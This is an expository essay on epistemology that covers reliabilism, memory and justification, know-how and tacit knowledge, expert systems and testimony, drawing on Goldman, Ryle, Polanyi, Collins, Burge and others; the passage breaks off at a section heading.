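A well-known difficulty for the virtue view concerns a man driving through a district full of fake barns, which look exactly like real ones from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes that it is a barn. He is right because he sees the barn and his eyesight is good, but many philosophers think he does not know that it is a barn, since he would have been wrong about any of the others nearby. Sosa can accept that the man has basic knowledge, which he calls animal knowledge, and deny that he has reflective knowledge, which also requires a competent grasp of how reliable one's belief is. Those who think the man doesn't know at all would have to find another requirement for knowledge. The difficulty arises because "true because of competence" leaves open how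 much of the credit must go to the believer and how much can go to favourable circumstances.

### Whether the past matters when it leaves no trace

On a *current time-slice* view, whether a belief is justified depends only on what is true of the believer at the time. The past still matters indirectly, since a woman may have good evidence today because she read a good study last year and remembers its findings. The dispute is over whether two people who are exactly alike now could differ in justification because of their pasts.

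A time-slice theorist can accept that justification depends on more than a belief's content. She can say that the mathematician is justified because she remembers doing the calculation, while the man who guessed has no such memory. She can also agree that a belief is doxastically justified only if the believer's reasons cause or sustain it. She may hold only that what a person has good reason to believe now depends on his current state.

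Goldman's main argument against time-slice views is that people forget their evidence. Someone may be unable to justify a belief because she no longer recalls the compelling evidence on which she formed it. Goldman thinks the belief is still justified, because memory has preserved its original justification. In a later paper, *Internalism Exposed*, he describes Sally, who read in the science pages of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for health. She still believes it but has forgotten where she learned it.

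Defenders of time-slice views reply that Sally still has a basis for her belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, some of them say that seeming to recollect something is a reason to believe it. This does not cover beliefs that a person is not currently thinking about, so others appeal to the *disposition* to recollect, which a person has even when she is asleep.

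Goldman answers with a second version of the story, in which Sally's only source was the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. She has forgotten this too, and her belief feels the same to her as in the first version. If seeming to recollect something justifies believing it, then she has acquired a justified belief merely by forgetting how bad her source was. Many philosophers think this is absurd. Others accept it, since a person who has lost all reason to doubt a belief may have no better option than to keep it. But even if Sally is now justified, it is hard to accept that she knows, given her source. Since her belief is true and her present state is the same in both versions, they make a strong case that knowledge depends on a belief's history, stronger than the case that justification does.

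Thomas Kelly's *Historical versus current time slice theories in epistemology* (2016) examines Goldman's argument. Goldman relies on the principle that, roughly, a once-justified belief stays justified for as long as memory preserves it, unless a reason for doubt turns up. Kelly rejects this principle, but he also rejects the attempt of two time-slice theorists, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, to explain the same cases by dispositions to recollect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his objection is that remembering is what justifies a belief, and people can remember things they are not disposed to recollect.

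Kelly has a different argument for the historical view, based on reasoning that takes time. Two diners each want to tip 20 percent. One, whose bill is $15.50, works out that 10 percent is $1.55 and doubles it to get $3.10. The other, whose bill is $13.50, makes a serious mistake and also gets $3.10, although the right answer is $2.70. By the time they finish, both have forgotten how much their bills were, and their states of mind are alike in every relevant respect. A time-slice theorist has to say that their beliefs are equally justified, but Kelly thinks only the diner who calculated correctly has a justified belief.

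The case is persuasive, but a time-slice theorist could reply that each diner has the same reason to trust the figure she has just reached. McGrath's *The justification of memory beliefs* distinguishes historical justification from justification to retain a belief, which may explain why both reactions seem reasonable. We could then say that the diner who made the mistake has no historical justification for her belief but may be justified in keeping it until she finds a reason not to.

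*Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* (Frise, 2017) gives another argument against the principle about memory. It describes a man who has forgotten his evidence for a justified belief, and an exact mental duplicate of him who, like Swampman in the better-known thought experiment, has only just come into existence. If the duplicate's belief is not justified, then two people with identical minds differ in justification, even though the duplicate has never reasoned badly or trusted a bad source. If his belief is justified, something other than memory's preservation of past justification must explain why, and the same explanation might work for the original man.

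Frise also describes a woman who learned something from a history textbook but has forgotten where she learned it. She now discovers that the book is mostly false. If this discovery undermines her belief, she loses her justification because of something that, as far as she can tell, is unrelated to the belief. If it doesn't, her belief is still justified by a book she has good reason to distrust. A historical theory of knowledge can handle this case more easily than a historical theory of justification. It can hold that whether the woman *knew* depends on whether she originally learned the fact in a reliable way, and leave open what is reasonable for her to believe now.

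### The clairvoyant and the demon's victim

Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability alone does not justify a belief if the believer has no idea that he is reliable. He imagined a man named Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York City, without a vision of the city or any other experience that goes with the belief. BonJour thinks Norman is not justified in believing this, although a perfectly reliable process produced his belief.

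Goldman himself later developed one reply, which explains how people make such judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of it, people keep one mental list of processes they consider reliable and another of processes they consider unreliable. When they hear about Norman, they match his power to extrasensory perception, which is on their list of unreliable processes, even though in the story his power is reliable. This may well explain why people refuse to call Norman justified. But if they refuse because their lists are out of date, they could be mistaken. And if a justified belief is simply one produced by a process on someone's approved list, then reliability matters only because it influences what people put on the list.

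Jack Lyons instead adds the requirement that a belief not based on inference come from what he calls a primal system. Such a system works without any reasoning the person could observe in himself and develops through a combination of learning and innate constraints. Eyesight qualifies, but Norman's power does not if he acquired it suddenly through an accident or a surgeon's prank. Like the virtue view, this reply makes justification depend even more on the process that produces a belief, because producing a high proportion of true beliefs is no longer enough.

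The *new evil demon problem* is the reverse of Norman's case. A demon gives people experiences exactly like ours, but nearly everything they believe about their surroundings is false. Their perception is unreliable, so Goldman's principles seem to imply that their beliefs are unjustified. Yet they respond to their experiences in the same way we do, so if we are justified, it seems unfair to say that they are not.

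Some reliabilists say that we should judge the victims' perception by how reliable such perception is in our world. Goldman considered a similar reply in 1979, when he discussed a benevolent demon who makes wishful thinking reliable by making wishes come true. Juan Comesaña distinguishes two senses of "justified", one concerning reliability in our world and the other concerning reliability in the victim's. The victim is justified in the first sense but not the second. A less conciliatory reply draws on Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows. Because the victims know much less than we do, they have less evidence, even though everything looks the same to them.

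The demon problem is a more serious threat to reliabilism about justification than to the claim that *knowledge* depends on process. The victims' beliefs about their surroundings are false, so both sides can agree that the victims don't know what is around them. Norman is a harder case for the process view of knowledge, because his belief may be true, and if it is, he isn't right by coincidence.

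### Which process produced the belief?

An objection that Goldman raised in his original paper has proved harder to answer. A particular sequence of events, such as light entering someone's eyes on a certain afternoon and causing a belief, happens only once, so it has no rate of producing true beliefs. Only a *type* of process has such a rate, and every sequence of events belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that reliabilism has no implications for particular cases until someone specifies which type matters.

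Their main example is a woman with good eyesight who knows her trees. She looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. Suppose instead that it is dusk, and that a process must produce true beliefs at least 90 percent of the time to justify them. Suppose also that vision in general produces true beliefs 95 percent of the time, vision at dusk 70 percent, and this woman's recognition of trees by their leaves 99 percent. Her belief is then justified if the relevant process is vision in general or her recognition of leaves, but not if it is vision at dusk. All three descriptions of the process are correct, and the tree, the light and the woman are the same under each.

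Combining the descriptions doesn't obviously help. Her rate for recognising leaves at dusk might be 85 percent or 93 percent, and we could add that she was looking through a window and had just woken up. If we add enough details, the type will have only one instance. That type is 100 percent reliable if her belief is true and completely unreliable if it is false, so every true belief would be justified, including the lucky guess about the logarithm. But if we choose a very broad type, we group good beliefs with bad ones. Conee and Feldman point out that a quick glance can justify someone in believing that there is a tree in the garden, but not that it has a certain number of leaves.

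Conee and Feldman require a solution to select types of belief-forming process by a general principle, to give plausible verdicts, and to do so without relying on a prior judgment about how good the evidence is. Otherwise, reliabilists could choose whichever type gives the answer they want in each case. Conee and Feldman compare this to a theory that the "suitable" type of horse wins races, where the only way to find out which type is suitable is to see which horse wins. After examining common-sense categories, scientific categories and appeals to context, they conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

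William Alston, for example, suggested that each process belongs to a natural kind, as each person belongs to the human species. But a single act of seeing is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process, and different sciences use each of these categories. Mark Heller held that the relevant type varies with the context in which someone talks about knowledge. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, notes the doubt that context always narrows the choice to a single type. He also reports Comesaña's argument that other theories face the generality problem too, including Conee and Feldman's theory that justification depends on evidence. They must explain what it is to base a belief on evidence, and that seems to require picking out a process. If Comesaña is right, the problem gives us no reason to prefer a rival theory of justification, but it remains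 unsolved.

Olsson thinks much of the disagreement is about an empirical question, how often people agree when they judge whether a belief came from a reliable process. If nearly everyone who hears about the woman at the window thinks of the same type of process, the ordinary concept of justification may already determine which type is relevant, even though no philosopher has managed to state the rule. He thinks work in cognitive psychology favours this optimistic view, but says further experiments are needed to settle the matter. Agreement would show that people use the concept consistently, but not that the type they choose is important for any other reason. People might also agree less about unfamiliar cases, such as whether a language model's answer comes from predicting text or from a narrower process of answering questions about gardens.

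The generality problem gives some support to those who prefer to study contents. They can say exactly what the woman believes, whereas no single process with a single success rate can be identified as the one that produced her belief. This advantage is limited, because it can also be hard to say when two people believe the same thing, as Frege's example of the two men who speak of Dr Lauben shows. The problem also does not show that origins are irrelevant, since a belief that comes from wishful thinking is still a poor candidate for knowledge even if nobody can say exactly how broadly to describe wishful thinking.

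### Whether a better process makes a true belief more valuable

Even if knowledge depends on how a belief arose, we can ask why that matters if the belief is true. Plato raises this question in the *Meno*. Socrates says that a man who knows the road to the city of Larissa can guide others there. But a man who has never travelled the road, and merely has a correct opinion about which one it is, will guide them just as well.

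Socrates then compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary craftsman, which run away unless someone ties them down. True opinions are useful for as long as they stay, but they tend to escape until a person works out why they are true. The man who knows the road should therefore be less likely to change his mind if the path becomes steep or a stranger contradicts him. Socrates concedes a lot to the content view here, because the two opinions are equally good guides as long as both men keep them. His answer also depends on knowledge being more stable than true opinion, and sometimes it isn't. A stubborn man may never give up a lucky guess, and a careful one may give up something he knows when he meets a clever but mistaken argument.

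Linda Zagzebski makes the problem harder for reliabilists by comparing beliefs to cups of espresso. A good cup is no better for having come from a machine that usually makes good espresso. Similarly, if we want a belief to be true, a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable process. We may use a machine's reliability to predict how the coffee will taste, but we no longer need the prediction once we have tasted it. Zagzebski thinks the mistake is to treat beliefs as products. She compares a knower to someone who performs an act, which can be better because of the motive behind it, and so finds the extra value in what the person does.

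Sosa and Greco can give a related answer. People admire an archer who hits the target through skill more than one who hits it because of the wind, even though both arrows land in the same place. If knowledge is success through competence, it may be valuable in the same way. But this value belongs to the performance, and somebody who only needs the arrow in the target has no reason to prefer the skilful shot. Some skilful performances, such as correctly counting the blades of grass on a lawn, also seem to have very little value.

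Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson defend reliabilism in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (2009). They argue that someone who knows something is more likely to have further true beliefs of a similar kind than someone who merely believes it truly. In one of their examples, a driver on the way to Larissa comes to a fork in the road, and her navigation system correctly tells her which way to go. Her chance of going the right way at the next fork is 95 percent if the system is reliable and right 95 percent of the time, but only 50 percent if it is unreliable and right half the time. Similarly, a reliable coffee machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow.

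The argument works only if similar questions come up again, the person still has the same method available and is inclined to use it, and the method remains reliable. Goldman and Olsson think these conditions usually hold. They concede that the benefit lies in the driver's later beliefs. Her belief about the first fork is no better a guide than the same belief from an unreliable system. If there were no second fork and she never used the system again, this argument would give her no reason to prefer knowing the way to being right by luck. Goldman and Olsson add that people may come to value reliable belief-formation for its own sake, because it often leads to further true beliefs. That could explain why people would still prefer knowledge at the last fork, even though it would be no more useful there than a belief that was true by luck.

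## The view that knowledge is an ability

Turri's two basketball fans believe the same premises and draw the same conclusion from them, but only one of them reasons well. A dialogue published in 1895 by the mathematician and novelist Lewis Carroll suggests that telling the other fan the correct rule of inference would not be enough to fix his reasoning, even if he accepted the rule as true. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that a statement stored in a book or a memory is not knowledge until somebody is able to use it.

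### Why the Tortoise never reaches the conclusion

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise dictate a small piece of Euclid's geometry to Achilles:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles and the Tortoise agree that readers of Euclid will take Z to follow from A and B. But the Tortoise points out that someone might accept A and B without accepting a further statement, C, "If A and B are true, Z must be true." He asks Achilles to treat him as such a reader and to force him, by logic, to accept Z.

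Achilles asks him to accept C, and the Tortoise readily agrees once Achilles has written it down. Achilles says that he must now accept Z, because Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another "if" statement, and that he might also fail to see that it is true. So Achilles writes down (D), "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise accepts D too, but still not Z. Achilles protests that logic now leaves the Tortoise no choice, and the Tortoise has him add that to the notebook as (E). Months later they are still adding steps, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one and expects several million more.

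The Tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles asks him to accept. A and B already entail Z, so each new premise adds nothing to what follows from the list. But the Tortoise has not inferred Z, and accepting more statements cannot replace that step. Logicians distinguish axioms, which are statements, from rules of inference, which permit a move from some statements to another. A formal system with no rules proves only its axioms, however many it has.

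Carroll does not say what moral he draws from *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), logicians had responded at once to his earlier barbershop puzzle, but nobody responded to this one in his lifetime. Philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

A natural objection is that the Tortoise doesn't really understand C, which says that Z is true if A and B are. Someone who accepts A, B and C but not Z has not grasped what "if" means. This may well be right, but it supports the ability view, because it implies that understanding an "if" statement includes being ready to reason with it. Someone who merely has the sentence in his notebook would not yet understand it.

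### Ryle's stupid chess player

Fifty years later, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the puzzle to argue against a general view of intelligence. *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946) distinguishes knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something. Ryle's opponents, whom he calls intellectualists, think that people act intelligently by first considering truths and then acting on them, so that knowing how reduces to knowing that.

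Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player might be able to recite them all on demand and still play badly. An intellectualist could say that he has learned only the words and would play well if he considered the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle answers that the player probably would not think of it then, and even if he did, he might not see how it applied to the position on the board. Explaining how to apply it would only give him another maxim to misapply. Ryle compares him to a dull pupil in Carroll's predicament, who "considers reasons, but he fails to reason".

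Ryle also argues, more generally, that an act can be intelligent even if the person has not first considered a rule. Suppose that every intelligent act required the person first to consider a suitable rule in an intelligent way. People can consider rules well or badly, for example by picking an irrelevant one, so considering a rule intelligently would itself require an earlier act of intelligent consideration. That act would require another before it, and so on, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

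For Ryle, knowing a rule of inference is being able to make and check inferences of that kind. A good reasoner may never have heard the rule stated, and logicians could formulate it only because people were already reasoning well. But Ryle does not count every dependable habit as know-how. A trainer can drill a circus seal to perform a complicated trick, but a recruit who learns to read maps also learns to recognise and correct his own mistakes.

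Ryle says that even knowing an ordinary fact presupposes know-how. One of his two reasons is that to know a truth, a person must have discovered or established it, which takes skill. This seems too strict, because a child can apparently learn from a teacher that the United States is in North America without establishing anything.

Ryle's other reason is more persuasive. Suppose a man once found out that Oxford is 23 miles from Henley, and can still recite the figure from a list. Someone tells him that Nettlebed is 5 miles from Henley on the road to Oxford, but he can't say how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. He also can't criticise another person's wildly wrong estimate of a similar distance on a map. Ryle thinks we would say the man no longer knows the distance. Ryle calls this "museum-possession" of knowledge, in contrast to "workshop-possession".

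If the man's only difficulty is subtraction, he may plausibly still know the distance. This is less plausible if he cannot do anything with the figure and has no idea whether he could walk to Henley before lunch. The ability to use a fact comes in degrees, and Ryle does not say how much of it knowledge requires. But if Ryle is right that knowledge requires some, then Popper's unread tables contain no knowledge, although a suitable reader could learn a great deal from them.

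### Can know-how be knowledge of a fact after all?

Philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct Ryle's regress, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on knowledge how. On one reconstruction, it relies on the premise that people must contemplate a proposition before they can use their knowledge of it. This seems false. In Carl Ginet's example, a man leaving a room turns the doorknob and pushes. He is using his knowledge that this opens the door, but he need not formulate that thought. If knowledge of a truth can guide action directly, the regress does not start.

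Ginet's example does not deal with the chess player, who has all the truths and still can't play. Stanley and Williamson (2001) address this case in *Knowing How*, starting from grammar. To know *where* to find a bus is to know, of some place, that one can find a bus there, and to know *when* to leave is to know, of some time, that it is the time to leave. "Knows how to" has the same form, so it would be surprising if it reported an entirely different kind of knowledge. On their analysis, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if, for some relevant way *w*, she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle and she thinks of *w* under what they call a *practical mode of presentation*.

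This last condition is supposed to deal with someone who watches Hannah from the pavement and knows that *that* is a way to ride. He knows the right proposition, but not in the right way. Stanley and Williamson compare this to a man who mistakes a mirror for a window and sees somebody whose trousers are on fire. He believes that the person he sees has burning trousers, but he does not reach for water until he realises that he is looking at himself. His belief is about the same person and trousers before and after, but he now thinks of the person in a way that leads to action.

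They add that a person can know how to do something without being able to do it. A pianist who has lost both arms may still know how to play, and a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that she cannot do herself. These examples are a problem for the view that know-how is simply present ability. Ryle's followers can answer that the pianist has kept most of her skill and lost only the means of exercising it. The instructor is harder for them to explain, unless she knows only how the stunt is done and how to teach it.

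*Practical modes of presentation* (Glick, 2015) argues that the special way of thinking does not solve the problem Stanley and Williamson introduced it to solve. It seems possible to know, of any way of swimming, that it is a way to swim, and still not know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson could define a practical way of thinking as one that only people with the skill have, but this would put the ability back into the analysis under another name. *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) describes their account as highly contested, and philosophers on both sides have since proposed alternatives.

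If Stanley and Williamson's argument succeeds, it shows that what a skilled person knows is a kind of content, but not that the person can pass this content on without loss. Hannah can point to her own bicycle riding and tell her brother that this is a way to ride. If he believes her, he knows the same proposition as she does. But he will still fall off, because he lacks her practical way of thinking about it and will have to get that by practising.

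### What a cyclist cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher, observed that we know more than we can tell. People can recognise a friend's face among thousands, for instance, but cannot say which features they recognise it by. Such knowledge is called *tacit*. Hosinski (1983), in *Process, Insight, and Empirical Method*, remarks that Polanyi's "personal knowledge" seems far from Popper's epistemology without a knowing subject.

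Polanyi also discusses bicycles. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve keeps her up. In a steady turn,

1/r = g tan θ / v²,

where r is the radius of the curve, θ is the angle at which the bicycle leans, v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a lean of 5 degrees, a rider travelling at 5 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At 10 metres per second she needs a curve four times as wide. Few cyclists could state this rule, though they conform to it roughly every time they ride.

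Physicists can put the rule into words, however. But hearing it does little to help a beginner, who will fall before he has worked out the tangent. "We know more than we can tell" can therefore mean either that a skilled person cannot say what she is doing, or that saying it would not give anyone else the skill. Better descriptions might solve the first problem but not the second.

### The laboratories that could not copy a laser

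The British sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists pass on a technique, using the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO2") laser as his case. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but the electric current then tends to arc through the gas like a small lightning bolt instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending very short pulses across the tube. It first operated such a laser in 1968 and announced it early in 1970. The equipment was cheap, and someone who had already built one of the simpler models could build another in a few days.

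In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) identified seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser by the summer of 1971. He interviewed their members, usually toured the laboratories, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread to Britain. It was easy to tell whether a laboratory had succeeded, because its laser either worked or did not.

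Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser failed. One group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to operate, and gave up.

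In a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what the documents lacked. A circuit diagram shows that a wire connects a capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. The capacitor is big and heavy, so anyone working from the diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. The wire is then too long, and its inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current, is too high for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up, close to the electrode.

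Instructions were sometimes stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which another laboratory found impossible. Yet a third laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

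These findings do not all support the same conclusion. Some scientists deliberately withheld information. The early articles served mainly to claim priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what one publishes is never enough for anyone else to do it. In other cases the builders left out a detail because they did not know it mattered. Once someone notices that the wire must be short, one sentence can state it. Collins concedes that he can't rule out a laboratory one day succeeding from published sources. He mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, but the American group trying to follow it began by telephoning its authors and changed the electrode material as a result.

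So the study is good evidence that documents commonly omit what a newcomer needs, and that their authors often cannot tell what they have omitted. It is weaker evidence for Collins's claim that some tacit rules may be impossible to formulate in principle. He supports that claim with a philosophical argument, in which he mentions Achilles and the Tortoise. A pupil who learns algebra must know that "x" means the same in chalk as in ink, and on a warm day as on a cold one, but that it may stand for something else in the next problem. Such rules could be listed indefinitely, and the pupil would still not know from the list how to use "x" in a case it did not cover.

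### Rules taken from specialists

Computer scientists ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to build *expert systems*, programs meant to solve problems as a specialist would. In the early 1980s, developers interviewed specialists and wrote their answers as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". When a rule's conditions held, a separate program called the rule interpreter drew the conclusion, which the Tortoise would not do. Adding more rules would not have removed the need for the interpreter.

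Studer, Benjamins and Fensel, in *Knowledge Engineering* (1998), call this the transfer approach, because developers assumed that the knowledge already existed and they only had to collect it. It worked for small prototypes but did not produce large, reliable, maintainable programs. One reason was that specialists rely on a good deal of tacit knowledge that they could not report in interviews. Another was that the rules mixed different kinds of knowledge. In MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, facts about the causes of a particular disease stood alongside strategic advice, such as considering common causes first.

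Many rules also lacked a justification. William Clancey, who analysed MYCIN's rules, cited one against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently stain their teeth, but the rule does not include this reason. A doctor who knows it can see that she should break the rule if the child's life is in danger and no other drug will work.

Developers later came to regard their work as building a model that gets results similar to a specialist's in her field. On this approach, a developer tests and revises the model repeatedly, without trying to copy what is in the specialist's head or simulate how she thinks. Clancey found that programs written in quite different formats shared a pattern of reasoning, which he called *heuristic classification*. A medical program might abstract from a temperature of 41°C to "high temperature", match this to "infection",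 and then narrow it down to influenza. Developers could reuse the pattern in other fields and ask specialists for the particular facts each step needed.

This history supports Polanyi, but it is not a clean test of his view. Mixing strategy with facts would have made the programs hard to maintain even if the specialists could have stated everything they knew. *Making Knowledge Engineering Technology Work*, by Benjamins, Fensel and colleagues, attributes the poor quality of early systems to the habit of building prototypes quickly. The modelling approach also assumes that a program can match a specialist's results without acquiring her tacit knowledge, so it doesn't support the idea that only her own way of working can produce them.

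### Rebuilding what one has forgotten

The doctor who knows why the tetracycline rule exists could work it out again if she forgot it, but someone who had only memorised it could not. In *Truly Part Of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on AI and rationality, recommends testing any belief for this difference by asking, "How would I regenerate this knowledge if it were deleted from my mind?" Someone who believes that light is waves only because a physicist said so would have to ask again, whereas the physicists who first reached this conclusion had a way of finding it out.

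His companion piece, *Artificial Addition*, imagines a world in which people can add but don't know how they do it. Their pocket calculators contain a table of 10,201 sums, which experts typed in by hand to cover the numbers from 0 to 100. A calculator gives an error message for 200 plus 200, and if someone deletes the entry for 7 plus 6, it stays missing until a person types it in again. By contrast, a child who knows the 100 sums of single digits and how to carry can add numbers of any length, and if she forgets what 7 plus 6 is, she can count.

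Yudkowsky makes the test stricter by deleting more knowledge. He thinks he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he forgot every proof of it. He is less sure that he would notice there was anything to prove if he forgot the theorem too. He also wonders whether he could reinvent the idea of mathematical proof if nobody had ever told him about it. The test also shows who can fix a mistake. An apprentice shepherd who counts sheep by dropping pebbles into a bucket, without understanding why this works, will not know what to do if he drops in one too many.

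As a test of knowledge, however, it counts some people as knowing when they don't. Turri's second fan, who infers whatever he likes from any two premises, could use the same bad rule to rebuild his belief that the Spurs will win every time he forgot it.

It also excludes many people who do know. One commenter on the post objects that you can't work out the word for "desk" in another language without being given it, yet Spanish speakers know their own word for it. Another, in *Seq Rerun Truly Part Of You*, makes the same point about his given name. A third says that he avoids rote learning and derives things when he needs them, which leaves him with so few stored facts that he could not recover one if he lost it. He learns the way Yudkowsky recommends, but he would fail the test for the facts from which he derives everything else.

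Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that he is concerned with beliefs that explain things, not with names and vocabulary, since he offers the test mainly as a way to notice beliefs that are not connected to anything else. But a belief can be well connected even if its holder could not regenerate it. Suppose a woman saw a car go through a red light on an empty street with no cameras. She can describe the driver, point to where the car stopped and correct another person's account of the journey, so she can use what she knows, which is what Ryle means by having knowledge in the workshop and not merely in the museum. Yet if she lost the memory, no amount of intelligence would bring it back, because the event is over and left no trace. While she remembers it, she knows what happened as well as anyone could, and other people can find out only by taking her word for it.

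## Whether telling someone transfers knowledge

Suppose the woman who saw the car go through the red light tells her brother, and he believes her. We would naturally say that he now knows about it too, although he wasn't there. Philosophers call this learning from *testimony*, by which they mean any case of one person telling another something, not only statements in court. Many of them think that knowledge can pass between people in this way, but only from someone who already has it. They agree with Popper that one person's discovery can become common property, and with Goldman that somebody must first have come to believe it in a suitable way.

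Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, divide the view into two principles. *Sufficiency* is, roughly, the claim that if a speaker knows something and a hearer believes her when she says it, the hearer comes to know it too. *Necessity* is the claim that a hearer can't come to know something by believing a speaker who doesn't know it. They compare this to a bar tab, which a friend can pay for you if she has money but not if she is as broke as you are. Both principles have had many supporters, and there are many apparent counterexamples to each.

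### Producing knowledge and distributing it

The woman generated knowledge by seeing the car, and she may then have transmitted it by telling her brother. Greco complains that epistemologists have mostly studied generation, as if economics textbooks covered the production of goods but not their distribution. Many who do discuss testimony treat it as two acts of generation. On their account, the woman came to know by seeing the car, and her brother then came to know by acquiring good evidence of his own, which was that a sensible person had told him about it.

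Greco (2018) thinks this is incomplete, because a group that shares information needs two kinds of rules. *Education and the Transmission of Understanding* gives the example of a medical research team. When the team first acquires information, the main concern is quality, so the standards for designing experiments and analysing data should be strict. Once the team has it, the main concern is getting it to the members who need it. Greco therefore defines generated knowledge as true belief that meets the standards for acquiring information, and transmitted knowledge as true belief that meets the standards for distributing it. A member who believes a colleague's report can know the result without doing the work her colleague did to establish it.

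This explains why someone buying from the used-car salesman needs evidence of his honesty. They are not cooperating to share information, so the customer has to meet the stricter standards for acquiring it. When hearers can safely do less checking, it is often because other people have helped ensure that the speakers are reliable. Parents control whom their small children listen to, and professional rules make it likely that doctors are competent and honest with their patients.

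Greco concludes that we can't reduce transmission to generation. His examples show that some hearers need much less evidence than others, but they may not show that there are two fundamentally different ways of coming to know. Greco compares a stable social environment to the stable physical environment that makes perception possible. An opponent could use this comparison to argue that trust is a reliable process in a classroom and an unreliable one in a car showroom, just as eyesight is reliable in daylight and unreliable in fog. Greco could answer that a man who sees a mountain goat in good light has still done the looking himself, whereas a pupil relies on someone else to have done it.

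### Burge's comparison with memory

In *Content Preservation* (1993), the philosopher Tyler Burge explains this dependence by comparing testimony to memory. A mathematician who has reached the fortieth line of a proof may no longer have in mind how she established the third, so she relies on her memory for it. Burge thinks her memory just keeps the earlier result available, without adding a premise about its reliability to the proof. Her justification for the third line is still the reasoning she did at the time. Burge thinks testimony does the same between two people. When the mathematician tells a colleague her result, he has to hear her words, but they mainly give him access to the content. Her reasoning can then support his belief, even if he never learns what it was.

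Burge also thinks the hearer does not need an argument for trusting the speaker. If someone presents a claim as true and the hearer understands it, she is entitled to accept it unless she has stronger reasons not to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, he reserves "justification" for cases in which a person is aware of what entitles her to her belief. A small child can therefore be entitled to believe her teacher without any idea of what makes a teacher reliable.

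This puts Burge on Thomas Reid's side of an old dispute with David Hume. Hume thought that we should believe what people say only because we have observed that their reports usually match the facts. Reid replied that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in childhood, but children are more trusting than adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* adds, against Hume's side, that nobody has time to check enough reports about history, medicine and biology to establish that they are generally true. The usual objection to Reid's side is that it permits gullibility, since it seems to allow someone to believe an anonymous blogger merely because she has no particular reason to doubt him.

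A more specific objection to Burge is that a speaker, unlike memory, may want to deceive. Paul Faulkner argues that because people can lie, we should demand more of beliefs based on testimony than of beliefs based on perception. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green replies that people can also deceive our senses, for instance with fake objects. This is true, but we encounter lies much more often than fake objects.

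If Burge is right, whether a hearer knows something can depend on events he is completely unaware of. Goldman had hesitantly limited the relevant history to events within the believer's own nervous system, but Burge in effect extends it to other people.

### When the speaker knows but the hearer doesn't learn

Sufficiency seems to fail in an example from Fred Dretske, which Graham and Bachman describe. George can always recognise a Medoc, and he knows Medocs are Bordeaux wines. But he thinks Chianti is a Bordeaux too, because he has a vague idea that Tuscany is in southern Bordeaux. He drinks a Medoc at a dinner party and tells a friend the next day that he had a Bordeaux. George knows this, but Dretske thinks his friend does not, because George would have said the same if he had drunk Chianti.

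In another case, from the American philosopher Jennifer Lackey, Pierre is in Chicago for the first time and asks the nearest passer-by, Zoe, the way to the Sears Tower. Zoe knows it is six blocks east and tells him so. But everybody else in that part of the city is either incompetent or a liar, so Pierre is lucky to have asked her. He is like the driver who happened to look at the only real barn in the district.

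Supporters of Sufficiency often say that it holds only in normal circumstances, and these circumstances are not normal. The qualification is reasonable, but Graham and Bachman point out that it may weaken the case for Necessity. If a hearer needs something besides the speaker's knowledge, that other thing might be enough on its own. George knows what he drank, but his saying "I had a Bordeaux" is a poor indication that he had one. So perhaps a hearer needs a reliable *statement*, whether or not the speaker knows that it is true.

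### The teacher who does not believe her own lesson

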